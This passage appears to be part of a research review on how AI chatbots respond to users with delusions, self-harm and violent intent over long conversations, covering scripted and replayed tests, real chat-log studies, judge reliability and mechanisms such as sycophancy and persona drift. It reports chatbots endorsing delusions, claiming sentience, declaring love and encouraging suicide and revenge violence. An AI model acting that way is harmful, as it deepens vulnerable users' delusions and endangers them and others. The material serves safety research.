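xAI, which makes Grok, has promoted it as uncensored, although it isn't an uncensored model in the sense used here, and it did discourage Lee from stopping his medication when there was no history. Still, its results resemble one way an uncensored model might compare with a censored one over a long conversation. Grok began with a high risk score and changed little, while GPT-4o and Gemini began lower and ended above 2. Since these are unrelated models, the comparison can't show what removing refusals would do to any one of them.

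Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer with more conversation history because the history contained more evidence that something was wrong. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphor or philosophy. After 50 turns, it refused to help him design experiments on reality and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk. Both models also apologised for the chatbot's earlier replies. Another model had written those replies, but nothing in the conversation indicated this. Claude wasn't consistently safe. After the full conversation, it once told Lee that his awakening was real while trying to talk him out of recruiting followers.

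A short test would therefore have made GPT-4o and Gemini look safer than they were in a long conversation, and GPT-5.2 and Claude look less safe. The result also shows that long conversations don't inevitably weaken a model's safeguards. GPT-5.0 Instant helped build the delusion in September, but GPT-5.2 was resisting it by December, so better training may be enough to reverse the effect.

The study is small. Apart from a few repeats, the team collected one reply for each combination of model, history and message, or 200 in total. A single person rated most of them, though when several people rated the same reply, they agreed well. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history came before it, which might have influenced their scores.

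Nicholls and colleagues also used only one story. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises them for testing just five models, using a less controlled script and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The criticism about the number of models is fair. The looser script matters less than it seems, because every model received the same recording, however the researcher produced it. The claim that they left out delusions about AI is hard to accept, since Lee believes the chatbot is conscious, falls in love with it and thinks it is sending messages into his mind.

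### Public chatbots and programming interfaces

Nicholls and colleagues, like Au Yeung and colleagues, sent their messages through a programming interface, or API, which lets software communicate with a model directly. An API makes it easy to repeat a test and control what the model reads, but most people use a website or an app. These may add hidden instructions, memories of earlier chats and external filters, or pass some messages to a different model. Companies don't consistently disclose what they add.

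*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to compare APIs with public chat interfaces, which researchers almost never test. It found that the two can behave differently. A second test of the same API, two months after the first, found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

An API test can't establish how safe the public chatbot is, because the two interfaces differ. The chatbot might have a filter that blocks a harmful reply the API would let through, or a memory feature that brings back a delusion from last week's chat. The test could therefore overstate or understate the chatbot's risk, and only testing the public product would show which.

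The reversal is more troubling because even a careful result may soon be out of date. Nicholls and colleagues collected all their main data on 16 December 2025 and describe their findings as a snapshot of the models at that time. Two studies that disagree about a hosted model may both be right if they tested it in different months. Downloaded models are easier to study in this respect because their weights stay the same unless somebody changes them.

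### When the script itself gets darker

In most of these tests, the user's messages become more alarming as the conversation continues. Au Yeung and colleagues include plans to act only in the last three turns, and Aquilina and colleagues include hints of harm only in the last four. If a model does worse towards the end, the cause might be erosion over the course of the conversation or the greater difficulty of the later messages.

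Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of mild messages, 5% of worrying ones and 20% of alarming ones, no matter when they arrive. If a script has four of each in that order, the rate of harmful replies will rise from 1% at the start to 20% at the end, even though the length of the conversation has no effect. If the script began with the alarming messages, the same model would seem to improve over time.

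Aquilina and colleagues varied how quickly the simulated users declined, so that some stayed mildly distressed for eight turns and others stayed moderately distressed for eight. This made no noticeable difference to the average results. But every conversation lasted 16 turns and ended with the most alarming messages, so the comparison tests the speed of the decline, not the length of the conversation.

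Nicholls and colleagues kept the final message the same, so a more alarming final message can't explain their results. However, their longer history was also more delusional. They acknowledge this and doubt that an equally long but unremarkable conversation would do the same harm, but none of these studies tested that.

A scripted user also can't respond to good advice. In the conversations by Au Yeung and colleagues, he makes his plans at turn 10 even if the model gave him persuasive advice to see a doctor at turn 7. A real person might calm down, argue, close the app or call a relative. The conversations therefore can't show whether the model's replies would prevent the next stage or bring it on sooner. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* do react to what the model writes, but they still become more distressed on schedule, and their instructions forbid them from correcting anything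 the chatbot claims about itself.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) instead measured changes in the user's language. Language models played users who had already expressed delusional ideas, and these simulated users' delusional language increased over conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models. This shows that delusional language can escalate in a simulation, but not how often it does so in real people, because a model playing a user may follow the chatbot's lead more readily than a person would. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses messages from real users, but they were recorded earlier, so they don't change in response to a chatbot's new replies.

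Leaving a conversation isn't always a good outcome. Someone who gets tired of being told to see a doctor may stop using chatbots or switch to one that agrees with him. None of these tests can distinguish between these outcomes. They also can't show whether suggesting help works, since a model that recommends a helpline in every reply gets a perfect score for interventions even if nobody would call the helpline.

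## Real chat logs, counted and replayed

Real chat logs contain what people in trouble wrote and what a chatbot answered, whereas simulated users only write what somebody scripted or prompted. But few people want to share their most private conversations. Researchers have counted how often chatbots did something harmful in the logs they could get, and have replayed parts of those conversations to newer models.

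### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues collected their logs between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey and the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. The 19 people who reported harm, or in some cases their relatives, shared 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, because the team left out any that didn't. About half of the people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light. One person came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

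These logs can't show how common such cases are, since they come only from people who recognised the harm and were willing to report it. Most of the messages also come from a few people, with 31% in the largest log and 57% in the three largest. There is no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, but they may do this just as often with contented users.

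The team wrote 28 labels, called codes, for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, claiming to be sentient or discouraging violence. None of the codes concerns drugs. One participant talked to the chatbot about the psychedelic DMT, but the study doesn't measure how often chatbots encouraged drug use.

### How reliable the labels are

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A code usually counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 if it concerned harm. To check the judge, team members labelled 560 messages, with three people reading each one. For every code, the sample included ten messages the judge had picked out and ten random ones.

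The judge agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of the messages. Two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge labeled 299 of the 560 messages "yes" and the humans labeled 191 "yes". They agreed on 77.9% of the messages, and random labels at those rates would agree on 48.9%, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.566. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a similar measure, the humans' agreement with each other was 0.613. The judge was therefore almost as consistent with the humans as they were with each other, but this reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the judge.

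The judge missed only eight of the 191 messages that the humans had labelled, but it wrongly labelled 116 others. Such false alarms are a particular problem for rare behaviours. If a chatbot facilitated harm in one message out of 1,000, and the judge wrongly applied that label to one out of 100, there would be about ten false labels for every true one. The judge's reliability also varied by code, with a kappa of only 0.08 for whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

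Because of this problem, two researchers read every user message the judge had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones. This removed the false alarms but couldn't recover messages the judge had missed, for example because the user used a euphemism. The team checked the labels on the chatbots' replies only in the sample.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

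Moore and colleagues then checked whether the chatbot did any of the following at least once in the three messages after each of these confirmed messages.

| What the chatbot did | After a suicidal message | After a violent message |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% or 17% |

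The March 2026 preprint gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, without explaining the difference. The figure is a third in the introduction and a chart caption, but 17% in the main text of the results. The rate for discouraging violence, 16.7%, also rounds to 17%, so somebody may have copied the wrong number into the text, though that is only a guess. Even if the lower figure is right, the chatbots encouraged violence about as often as they discouraged it.

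The percentages are based on few cases. For example, 9.9% of 69 suicidal messages is about seven messages. A person in crisis may also send several violent messages in a row, so the 82 violent messages are not 82 independent tests.

In one of the violent cases, a man believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot told him to try to bring her back first, and then to take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. It gave him no instructions, so the code for facilitating violence, like the one for self-harm, also covers encouragement alone.

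The chatbots were much worse at discouraging violence than suicide. Au Yeung and colleagues found a similar gap in tests with scripted users. Models were more likely to direct users to help when the script concerned suicide. Developers may have put more work into handling suicide, where the right response is fairly well established. The violent messages in the real logs may also have been harder to recognise, since some were part of elaborate delusions about AI.

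### Romance, claims of sentience and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also tested which kinds of message come before long stretches of conversation. They predicted how many messages would follow each one, based on whether it had a given code and how far through the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

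The analysis uses what people and chatbots said to predict how long they kept talking, so it is not evidence that long conversations cause harm. The outcome it predicts is also just more conversation, which is not in itself an injury.

The analysis doesn't show that romance makes conversations longer either. A message halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10 messages after it, while one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore mostly tests whether romantic messages are more common in long conversations. They are, but an infatuated user might write more romantic messages and also talk for longer, whatever the chatbot said. People might also become romantic only after talking for a long time. The team acknowledges that its results are correlations and calls for research on cause and effect.

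If a chatbot's declarations of love do keep people talking, they could still add to the danger indirectly, through exposure.

### How a replay works

*DelusionEval*, by many of the same researchers, is a replay test built from the same logs. It uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people, most of them close to 20 messages long. The researchers chose histories in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, facilitating violence or discouraging self-harm. For harm-related behaviours, the conversation also had to include a message that a person had confirmed was suicidal or violent.

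As an example of a replay, suppose one of the logs belonged to the man with the noisy neighbour. He writes that the dog has kept him awake again, and the original chatbot answers that the neighbour must be doing it to test him. He then writes that he is going out tonight to tip the neighbour's bins over.

The program first gives the tested model only the man's first message. A judge scores the model's reply, and the program discards it. The model then receives the first message again, followed by the original chatbot's answer and the man's second message, and writes a new reply. The chatbot's answer is presented as the model's own, so the model appears to have come up with the idea that the neighbour was testing the man. The program repeats this to the end of the history, so 20 alternating messages produce ten replies to score.

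A behaviour's score is the percentage of replies, across all the relevant histories, that show that behaviour. Some of those replies respond to messages that don't mention harm, so even an ideal model probably wouldn't score 100% for discouraging self-harm.

The judge this time was GPT-5.1, which agreed with the human labels slightly less than Gemini did (a kappa of 0.509 versus 0.562). The researchers also list a cut-off of 5 for the harm codes, a score the judge's instructions describe as borderline, whereas Moore and colleagues reported using 9. The two studies' percentages therefore aren't directly comparable.

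GPT-4o facilitated harm in 6.7% of its replies in the replays, compared with 11.7% in the original logs, even though most of the original replies also came from some version of GPT-4o. The researchers expected an improvement because they had picked conversations that went badly. If a model gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and somebody collects only the harmful ones, most of them won't recur when the model answers again. The original product may also have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier chats that the replay leaves out, in which case the test would underestimate how badly the chatbot behaves in real use.

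### Losing discouragement without gaining facilitation

The most important result comes from a test in which the researchers restored up to 400 earlier messages from the conversation to the start of the same histories. With 350 extra messages, the model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

The abstract of *DelusionEval* doesn't name the model behind these two figures, but it is almost certainly GPT-5.4. The paper reports its tests of conversation length for that model. With no extra messages, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of its replies, leaving 30.0% that did not.

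Part of this rise might come from a change in the sample. Only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could be tested with that much history, and people who talk for that long may be in worse trouble. The researchers plot results for the same set of histories throughout for violence and delusional behaviour, but not for self-harm.

A longer history might also contain more examples of the bad behaviour for the model to copy. To separate this from the effect of length, the researchers fitted a simple equation to the results:

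chance of the behaviour = a + b × (extra messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier chatbot messages showing it / 0.1)

Here b is the effect of 100 extra messages when the share of earlier messages showing the behaviour stays the same. For GPT-5.4, 100 extra messages raised behaviour that suggested a personal relationship by about six percentage points and delusional behaviour by about four. They lowered discouragement of harm by about four points. Their effect on facilitating harm was indistinguishable from zero.

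Longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 less likely to argue against harm, but not detectably more likely to help with it. In the example of the neighbour's bins, the model would try to talk the man out of it after a short conversation. After a very long one, it would let the remark pass more often but would still seldom help him plan the trip.

A compliance test would miss this change. If someone says he is going to kill himself, a safe model can help mainly by objecting and suggesting where to get support. A model that has stopped objecting has lost most of its value as a safeguard, even if it never says anything a filter would block.

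The result is only weak evidence that long conversations leave GPT-5.4's facilitation of harm unchanged, because the model facilitated harm in just 0.4% of its replies without extra messages, or about two out of 480. If a longer history doubled that rate, there would be only two more such replies, which the analysis could hardly detect. Discouragement started at 63.2% and had much more room to fall, so the result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 discourages harm less often in long conversations.

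This result also comes from one unusually careful model. Grok 4.20 facilitated harm in 11.6% of its replies, so an increase would be much easier to see, but the researchers don't report a length test for it. In the replay test by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro became more likely to accept and add to a delusion as the conversation history grew. Other models may therefore both discourage harm less and encourage it more as a conversation gets longer.

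The equation doesn't completely isolate the effect of length either. It adjusts for how often the earlier chatbot had shown the same behaviour, but not for how desperate the user had become or how far the delusion had developed.

Less discouragement is also harmful only if discouragement works, and we can't tell from these logs whether it does. Moore and colleagues point out that many of their participants went through repeated crises while messaging the chatbot, which suggests that giving out a crisis line number may not be enough for everyone. They propose having trained responders join the conversation.

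### Models that neither help nor object

The replay test included 18 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and xAI. With self-harm and violence combined, they facilitated harm in 0% to 11.6% of replies and discouraged it in 5.0% to 63.2%. The table shows some of the results from the short histories, with self-harm and violence listed separately.

| Model | Facilitated violence | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged violence | Discouraged self-harm |
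|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 20.1% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 0.0% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.9% | 7.0% | 20.6% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Original chatbots | 14.6% | 7.0% | 19.1% | 28.0% |

A low rate of facilitation doesn't imply a high rate of discouragement. Qwen3.5-9B never facilitated self-harm, but discouraged it in only 5.7% of replies. It would seem about as safe as GPT-5.4 if we measured only facilitation. Grok 4.20 had the highest rates of facilitation, but discouraged self-harm at the same rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

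The columns for facilitation and discouragement also come from different histories, so they can't be added together. There were only 21 histories for facilitating self-harm and 40 for discouraging it. Zero cases of facilitation in about 200 replies would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5% if the replies were independent. They aren't, so the true rate could be higher.

Every model discouraged violence less often than self-harm, and every model facilitated violence at least as often as self-harm. The original logs showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to GPT-4o. The pattern might still depend on whose chats were replayed, since the histories for facilitating violence come from only four people.

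Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 facilitated violence about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4 discouraged harm 41.4 percentage points more often than GPT-4o (confidence interval 25.1 to 54.1). It also facilitated harm 6.2 points less often, though the evidence for this improvement is much weaker because the interval (0 to 15.2) reaches zero.

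Having the models reason for longer before replying made little difference. The researchers read the reasoning of a large Qwen model and found that it often treated the conversation as role-play or creative writing and concluded that its reply complied with its safety policies. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was alive within the story through the user's love. Nicholls and colleagues noticed that Grok also often treated a delusion as fiction.

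In one example labeled as facilitating self-harm, a user tells a Grok model that she will give up whatever purpose her life has if a certain man hasn't come to her by a certain date. The model solemnly replies that the date is fixed and repeats that everything will then end. The reply gives no method or information, so a compliance test would not count it. Such encouragement may be more dangerous than a reluctant answer to a factual question.

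### Ordinary conversations that go wrong after a clean start

The people in these logs had all been harmed. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chatbots also get worse during ordinary conversations. It used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, whose users got free access in exchange for letting researchers collect their chats anonymously.

The team wrote a code of conduct with advice from psychologists. It says, for example, that a chatbot shouldn't flatter users, pretend to have feelings, present itself as a replacement for human company or use tricks to keep people talking. They then searched for casual conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the code and a later reply broke it, and found 229.

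The code doesn't cover self-harm, drugs or violence, so breaking it isn't evidence of serious harm. It is relevant because it covers some of the behaviour found in the harmful logs, such as claims of sentience and declarations of affection. If that behaviour contributes to delusions, testing ordinary conversations could detect it before anyone is in crisis.

The figure of 229 doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The team began with 55,207 conversations that had a clean first reply, but the automatic filters stopped checking each one once the user wrote something other than small talk. Only 9.6% of second messages passed the filters.

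Huang and colleagues replayed the 229 conversations to 16 models. They paired each conversation with the rules a model might break in it, which gave 728 pairs. Grok 4.7 broke the rule in 20.1% of these pairs, compared with 13.8% in a separate test of first replies. The rate was also higher in the replayed conversations for GPT-6 Astra (24.0% vs. 19.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (64.7% vs. 30.8%), but slightly lower for GPT-4o (37.5% vs. 39.9%).

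The rises don't prove that the models got worse as the conversations continued. A rule counted as broken if any of the model's replies broke it, and there were about 2.4 replies per conversation. If Grok 4.7 had an independent 13.8% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, it would break it in about 30% of pairs, more than the actual 20.1%. The larger number of replies could therefore explain its whole rise. The same calculation gives about 59% for Claude Opus 4.6, which would explain nearly all of its rise. These comparisons are rough because the first replies came from a different set of conversations.

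A smaller experiment by the same team measured how often models broke rules at each reply. A language model played the user and continued 270 conversations with three older models for three more turns. When the first reply had followed a rule, the chance of breaking it was 25.6% at the second reply and 31.5% at the fourth. When the first reply had already broken the rule, the chance stayed close to 68%. Models that started by following a rule may become slightly more likely to break it, but the first reply seems to matter more than a few extra turns. These conversations are far too short to show what happens after hundreds of messages.

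The team also had AI models from three companies judge the same first replies. The judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order but gave different scores, with GPT-5.4 up to 12.8 percentage points stricter than Claude Opus 4.6 on the same model. The gap was widest for tricks to keep people talking, which GPT-5.4 flagged in 79.3% of the relevant replies and Claude in 49.3%.

If the same is true of *DelusionEval*, its ranking of models is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Its judge, GPT-5.1, comes from the same company as GPT-5.4, the model with the best record on discouraging harm. Huang and colleagues estimated that Claude, as a judge, favoured Claude Opus models by about four points relative to GPT-5.4. A bias of that size couldn't explain GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o, but it could matter when two models have similar scores.

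### Replaying another model's words

In all of these replays, a model responds to a history that another model helped write. In the original conversation, GPT-5.4 might have challenged the delusion on the first day, and the user might then have calmed down or left. The replays therefore test how well a model recovers from a bad situation, not how often it would get into one. They resemble real use in one respect, since a company may replace the model behind a chatbot partway through a user's long conversation.

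The replays also leave out the memory features of public chatbots. The researchers replaced real names with invented ones to protect privacy, but some of these were full names with professional titles, which look odd in an intimate chat and might lead a model to detect that it is being tested.

None of the tested models was uncensored, so the results don't directly show what happens when refusals are removed. But they give one reason to doubt that discouragement would disappear entirely. A classifier labelled only 5.4% of the replies in *DelusionEval* as refusals, and no single behaviour drew refusals in more than 18.4% of replies. Much of the discouragement must therefore have come in replies that argued against the harm while continuing the conversation. An uncensored model might keep some of that tendency or lose it along with its refusals.

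## Why earlier messages change later answers

A model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation. GPT-5.4 had no further training between the two tests, so when it argued against self-harm less often after a long history, it was using the same weights to respond to a different text.

### The same weights, a longer text

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. For each token it uses its weights and all the text so far to compute

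P(next token | weights, all earlier text)

A language model adds each token it chooses to the text, then uses the extended text to choose the next one. Each finished reply therefore becomes part of the input for every later reply.

Suppose the model tells the man with the noisy neighbour that the neighbour may be letting the dog bark on purpose. The next evening, in the same chat, he writes that he wants to tip the neighbour's bins over. The model's input now includes its earlier message siding with him. Speakers stay fairly consistent in most of the writing the model was trained on, so it is probably less likely to object here than in a new chat.

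Some models behave less safely as a conversation gets longer, which people often describe as safety training degrading. The conversation does not change the model's weights, though, and a new chat starts without the old text unless a memory feature copies parts of it over. Training a model on users' approval or editing out its refusals does change the weights, so the effects appear in every new chat.

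### How a model's replies affect its later ones

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for signs of this self-influence in the chat logs of 19 chatbot users with delusions. These were nearly the same messages that Moore and colleagues had counted earlier. A classifier had labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and the team tried to predict each label from the ones before it. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades over the following turns. Users and chatbots can each influence their own later messages and the other's.

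Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots. A user's delusional message began with more than four times the influence of one of the chatbot's own (5.68 against 1.25 on a log-odds scale), but that influence halved in less than half a turn. The influence of the chatbot's own message took about two and a half turns to halve. Since 28.6% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, a new endorsement often came before the influence of the last had faded, and the effects added up. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the log-odds of a delusional reply by 1.09, which roughly triples the odds, while the user's messages raised them by 0.24.

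The accumulated self-influence was sometimes much stronger, reaching at least 2.0 for about a quarter of the chatbots' messages. In the statistical model, a chatbot talking to a typical participant has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion when no earlier message has any influence. Adding 2.0 to the log-odds raises that chance to about 36%.

These results fit the idea that chatbots build on their own concessions, but they don't prove it. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject would produce similar runs of messages even if no message influenced the next. The classifier's input also included the three messages before each one it labelled, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause without an experiment, and that inducing delusions in people to run one would be unethical.

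### Drift away from the assistant character

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and later training teaches it to play one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three censored open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) move away from that character.

As a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues instructed the models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and asked each role the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a position for that role. They found the ordinary assistant's position in the same way, then subtracted the average position of the other roles. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. Any reply can be scored by how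 far along this axis the model's activations lie, and a high score means the model is close to its usual character.

The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

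Across all the roles, models that had drifted further from the assistant persona after one turn gave harmful answers more often at the next, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But drifting isn't harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, yet models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

The evidence on self-harm comes from two conversations. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and finally wanted to leave the world behind. Llama's score fell slowly during the conversation, and at the end Llama endorsed the wish. In the other, Qwen promised to be an isolated user's constant companion and missed a possible reference to suicide.

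To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum score and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the score and τ is the minimum. When v has length one and the minimum is 5, the formula raises a score of 3 to 5 by adding 2v to the activations. It does not change a score of 7.

This correction, called activation capping, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When the team replayed the two conversations with capping, Llama recognised the user's distress and Qwen gently suggested contact with other people.

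The 60% figure mostly concerns compliance, because those prompts asked for something harmful. Only the two examples cover encouragement of self-harm. Lu and colleagues had also used their case studies to validate the capping settings, so the replays aren't an independent test. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable available.

Drift was also less cumulative than the word suggests. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on its previous position. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score had changed since the previous reply. In one conversation, a prompt had made Qwen act as a broker of illegal financial information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back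 to its usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

Earlier messages may still matter substantially, though. A message sent late in an intimate conversation reflects much of what came before it, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, so the effects of the latest message and the history are hard to separate.

### Positions that shift during a discussion

A model may also change its position because the conversation contains arguments for doing so. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the question again. They use "belief" to mean only the answer a model states. They measured behaviour separately, by giving the model a task in which each available action implied a position.

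The models discussed moral dilemmas and requests that one model accepted and another refused. After a debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated answer 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 24.9% of the time. GPT-5 changed its answer 72.7% of the time when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Reading alone had a smaller effect. After reading long political texts, models changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their stated answers on political questions.

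Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude's stated answers changed early and then levelled off, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who only asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss later changes in what it does.

These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't measure a loss of safety. Claude often refused the risky requests, and Geng and colleagues report that this made it more likely to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's large shift may therefore have been towards caution.

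Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular sentences caused the shifts after reading. They hid the sentences most closely related to each question, and in a separate test showed the model only those sentences. They conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than specific information. The results for Grok 4 on conservative texts don't support this very well. Its answers shifted 90% of the time whether it read the full text, the text without the 200 most relevant sentences, or only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text was enough to cause the shifts.

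### Warmth and agreement

A model can become more sycophantic and still refuse harmful requests as often as before. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, changing the content as little as they could, and trained five models on them. They compared each warm model with its original version on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories.

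Training models to reply warmly raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Training the models on cold, direct replies didn't have this effect, so further training alone can't explain it. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

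The context can produce some of the same effect without any training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the work, tested two models that were told at the start of the chat to be warm. Their error rates rose by up to 12 and 14 points when users stated false beliefs, although the effect was weaker and less consistent than after training.

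A long, affectionate conversation might act like such an instruction, since it fills the context with warm replies and sad disclosures. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested single questions, so they didn't measure whether sycophancy grows with conversation length. Giving a wrong answer about a fact is also very different from approving of suicide.

### How constant agreement can still lead to a spiral

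A conversation can become more dangerous even if the model's tendency to agree never changes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show this with a mathematical model of a user and a chatbot. The user wants to know whether something is true, starts out undecided, and updates her belief by the rules of probability. Each round has four steps:

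1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one piece of evidence at random, truthfully.
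4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

To work through one round, suppose the man with the noisy neighbour is undecided about whether the neighbour makes the dog bark on purpose. In fact, he doesn't. The man happens to voice his suspicion, and the chatbot reports evidence for it. Such evidence would turn up with probability 3/5 if the suspicion were true and 2/5 if it were false, so his new belief is

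(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

He is now 60% sure, so he has a 60% chance of voicing the suspicion in the next round. If he did, a sycophantic chatbot would support it again. Each supporting reply multiplies his odds by 1.5. He passes 99% certainty, or odds of 99 to 1, once he has received 12 more replies for the suspicion than against it, since 1.5^12 is about 130.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of flattery, π. With an impartial chatbot, the simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood. With a chatbot that always flattered, half of them did, and the other half became sure of the truth because they had happened to lean that way first. Even a chatbot that flattered 10% of the time caused significantly more false certainty than an impartial one.

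This "ideal" reasoner wrongly trusts the chatbot, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter and tries to estimate how often it does. This user was much less likely to be deceived, but a moderately flattering chatbot still put her at greater risk than an impartial one. Heavy flattery was easier to detect. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also reduced the risk, though it could still mislead users by choosing which truths to report.

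The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources of evidence, and the model covers belief in a single claim, not a decision to hurt anyone. It shows that a spiral can happen even when the user is rational and the chatbot doesn't change, but it doesn't show how often real people spiral. Mehta and colleagues provide some evidence that the loop exists in practice. In their logs, the chatbots' delusional messages helped predict the users' later delusional messages, even after accounting for the users' own earlier messages.

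### Gradual decline or sudden switch

The mechanisms suggest different courses for a single conversation:

| Mechanism | Expected course |
|---|---|
| The model builds on its own concessions | Safe until a first concession, then mostly unsafe |
| The model drifts out of character | Follows the user's messages, and recovers if they return to ordinary tasks |
| Arguments shift the model's position | Stated answers change early and level off, while actions keep changing |
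| Agreement strengthens the user's belief | Speeds up once the user leans one way, but only in some conversations |

Averages over many conversations can hide these differences. If 10 of 100 conversations switch from safe to unsafe at the first reply, another 10 at the second, and so on, the share of safe replies falls by ten percentage points per reply, even though each conversation changes abruptly.

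*CompanionSafe*, a 2026 test of ten models that play companion characters, reports an average unsafe rate of 9.80% for conversations of one turn, 19.71% for three, 25.08% for five and 28.14% for seven. The rise slows with length, but these averages don't show whether models become unsafe gradually, because many sudden switches could produce the same curve. If one unsafe reply is enough to make a conversation count as unsafe, the rate could also rise because longer conversations give a model more chances to fail.

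In the medical conversations that Jamil and Schmitt tested, the change from safe to unsafe replies seemed more sudden. Of the 1,789 conversations that began safely and later turned unsafe, 1,565, or 87%, did so at the second reply. Only 93 went from a safe first reply to a "leaky" second one (between safe and unsafe) and then to an unsafe third. The wording of the user's first follow-up may partly explain the sudden change.

 

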